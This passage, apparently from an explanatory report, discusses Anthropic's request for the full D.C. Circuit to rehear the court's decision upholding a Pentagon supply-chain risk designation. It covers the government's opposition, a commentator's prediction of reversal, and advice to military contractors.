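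According to the same petition, the majority treated the Pentagon's procedural failings as harmless on the grounds that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. But the government dropped its main factual claim after Anthropic had a chance to answer it in court, so hearing from Anthropic earlier might have kept a false claim out of the official justification, even if the decision had stayed the same.

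Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that a reversal is possible, but estimating its likelihood would also require knowing how many such rulings the full court left alone. In the meantime, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises military contractors to treat the designation upheld by the D.C. Circuit as binding, even though the California court has permanently blocked the other designation.
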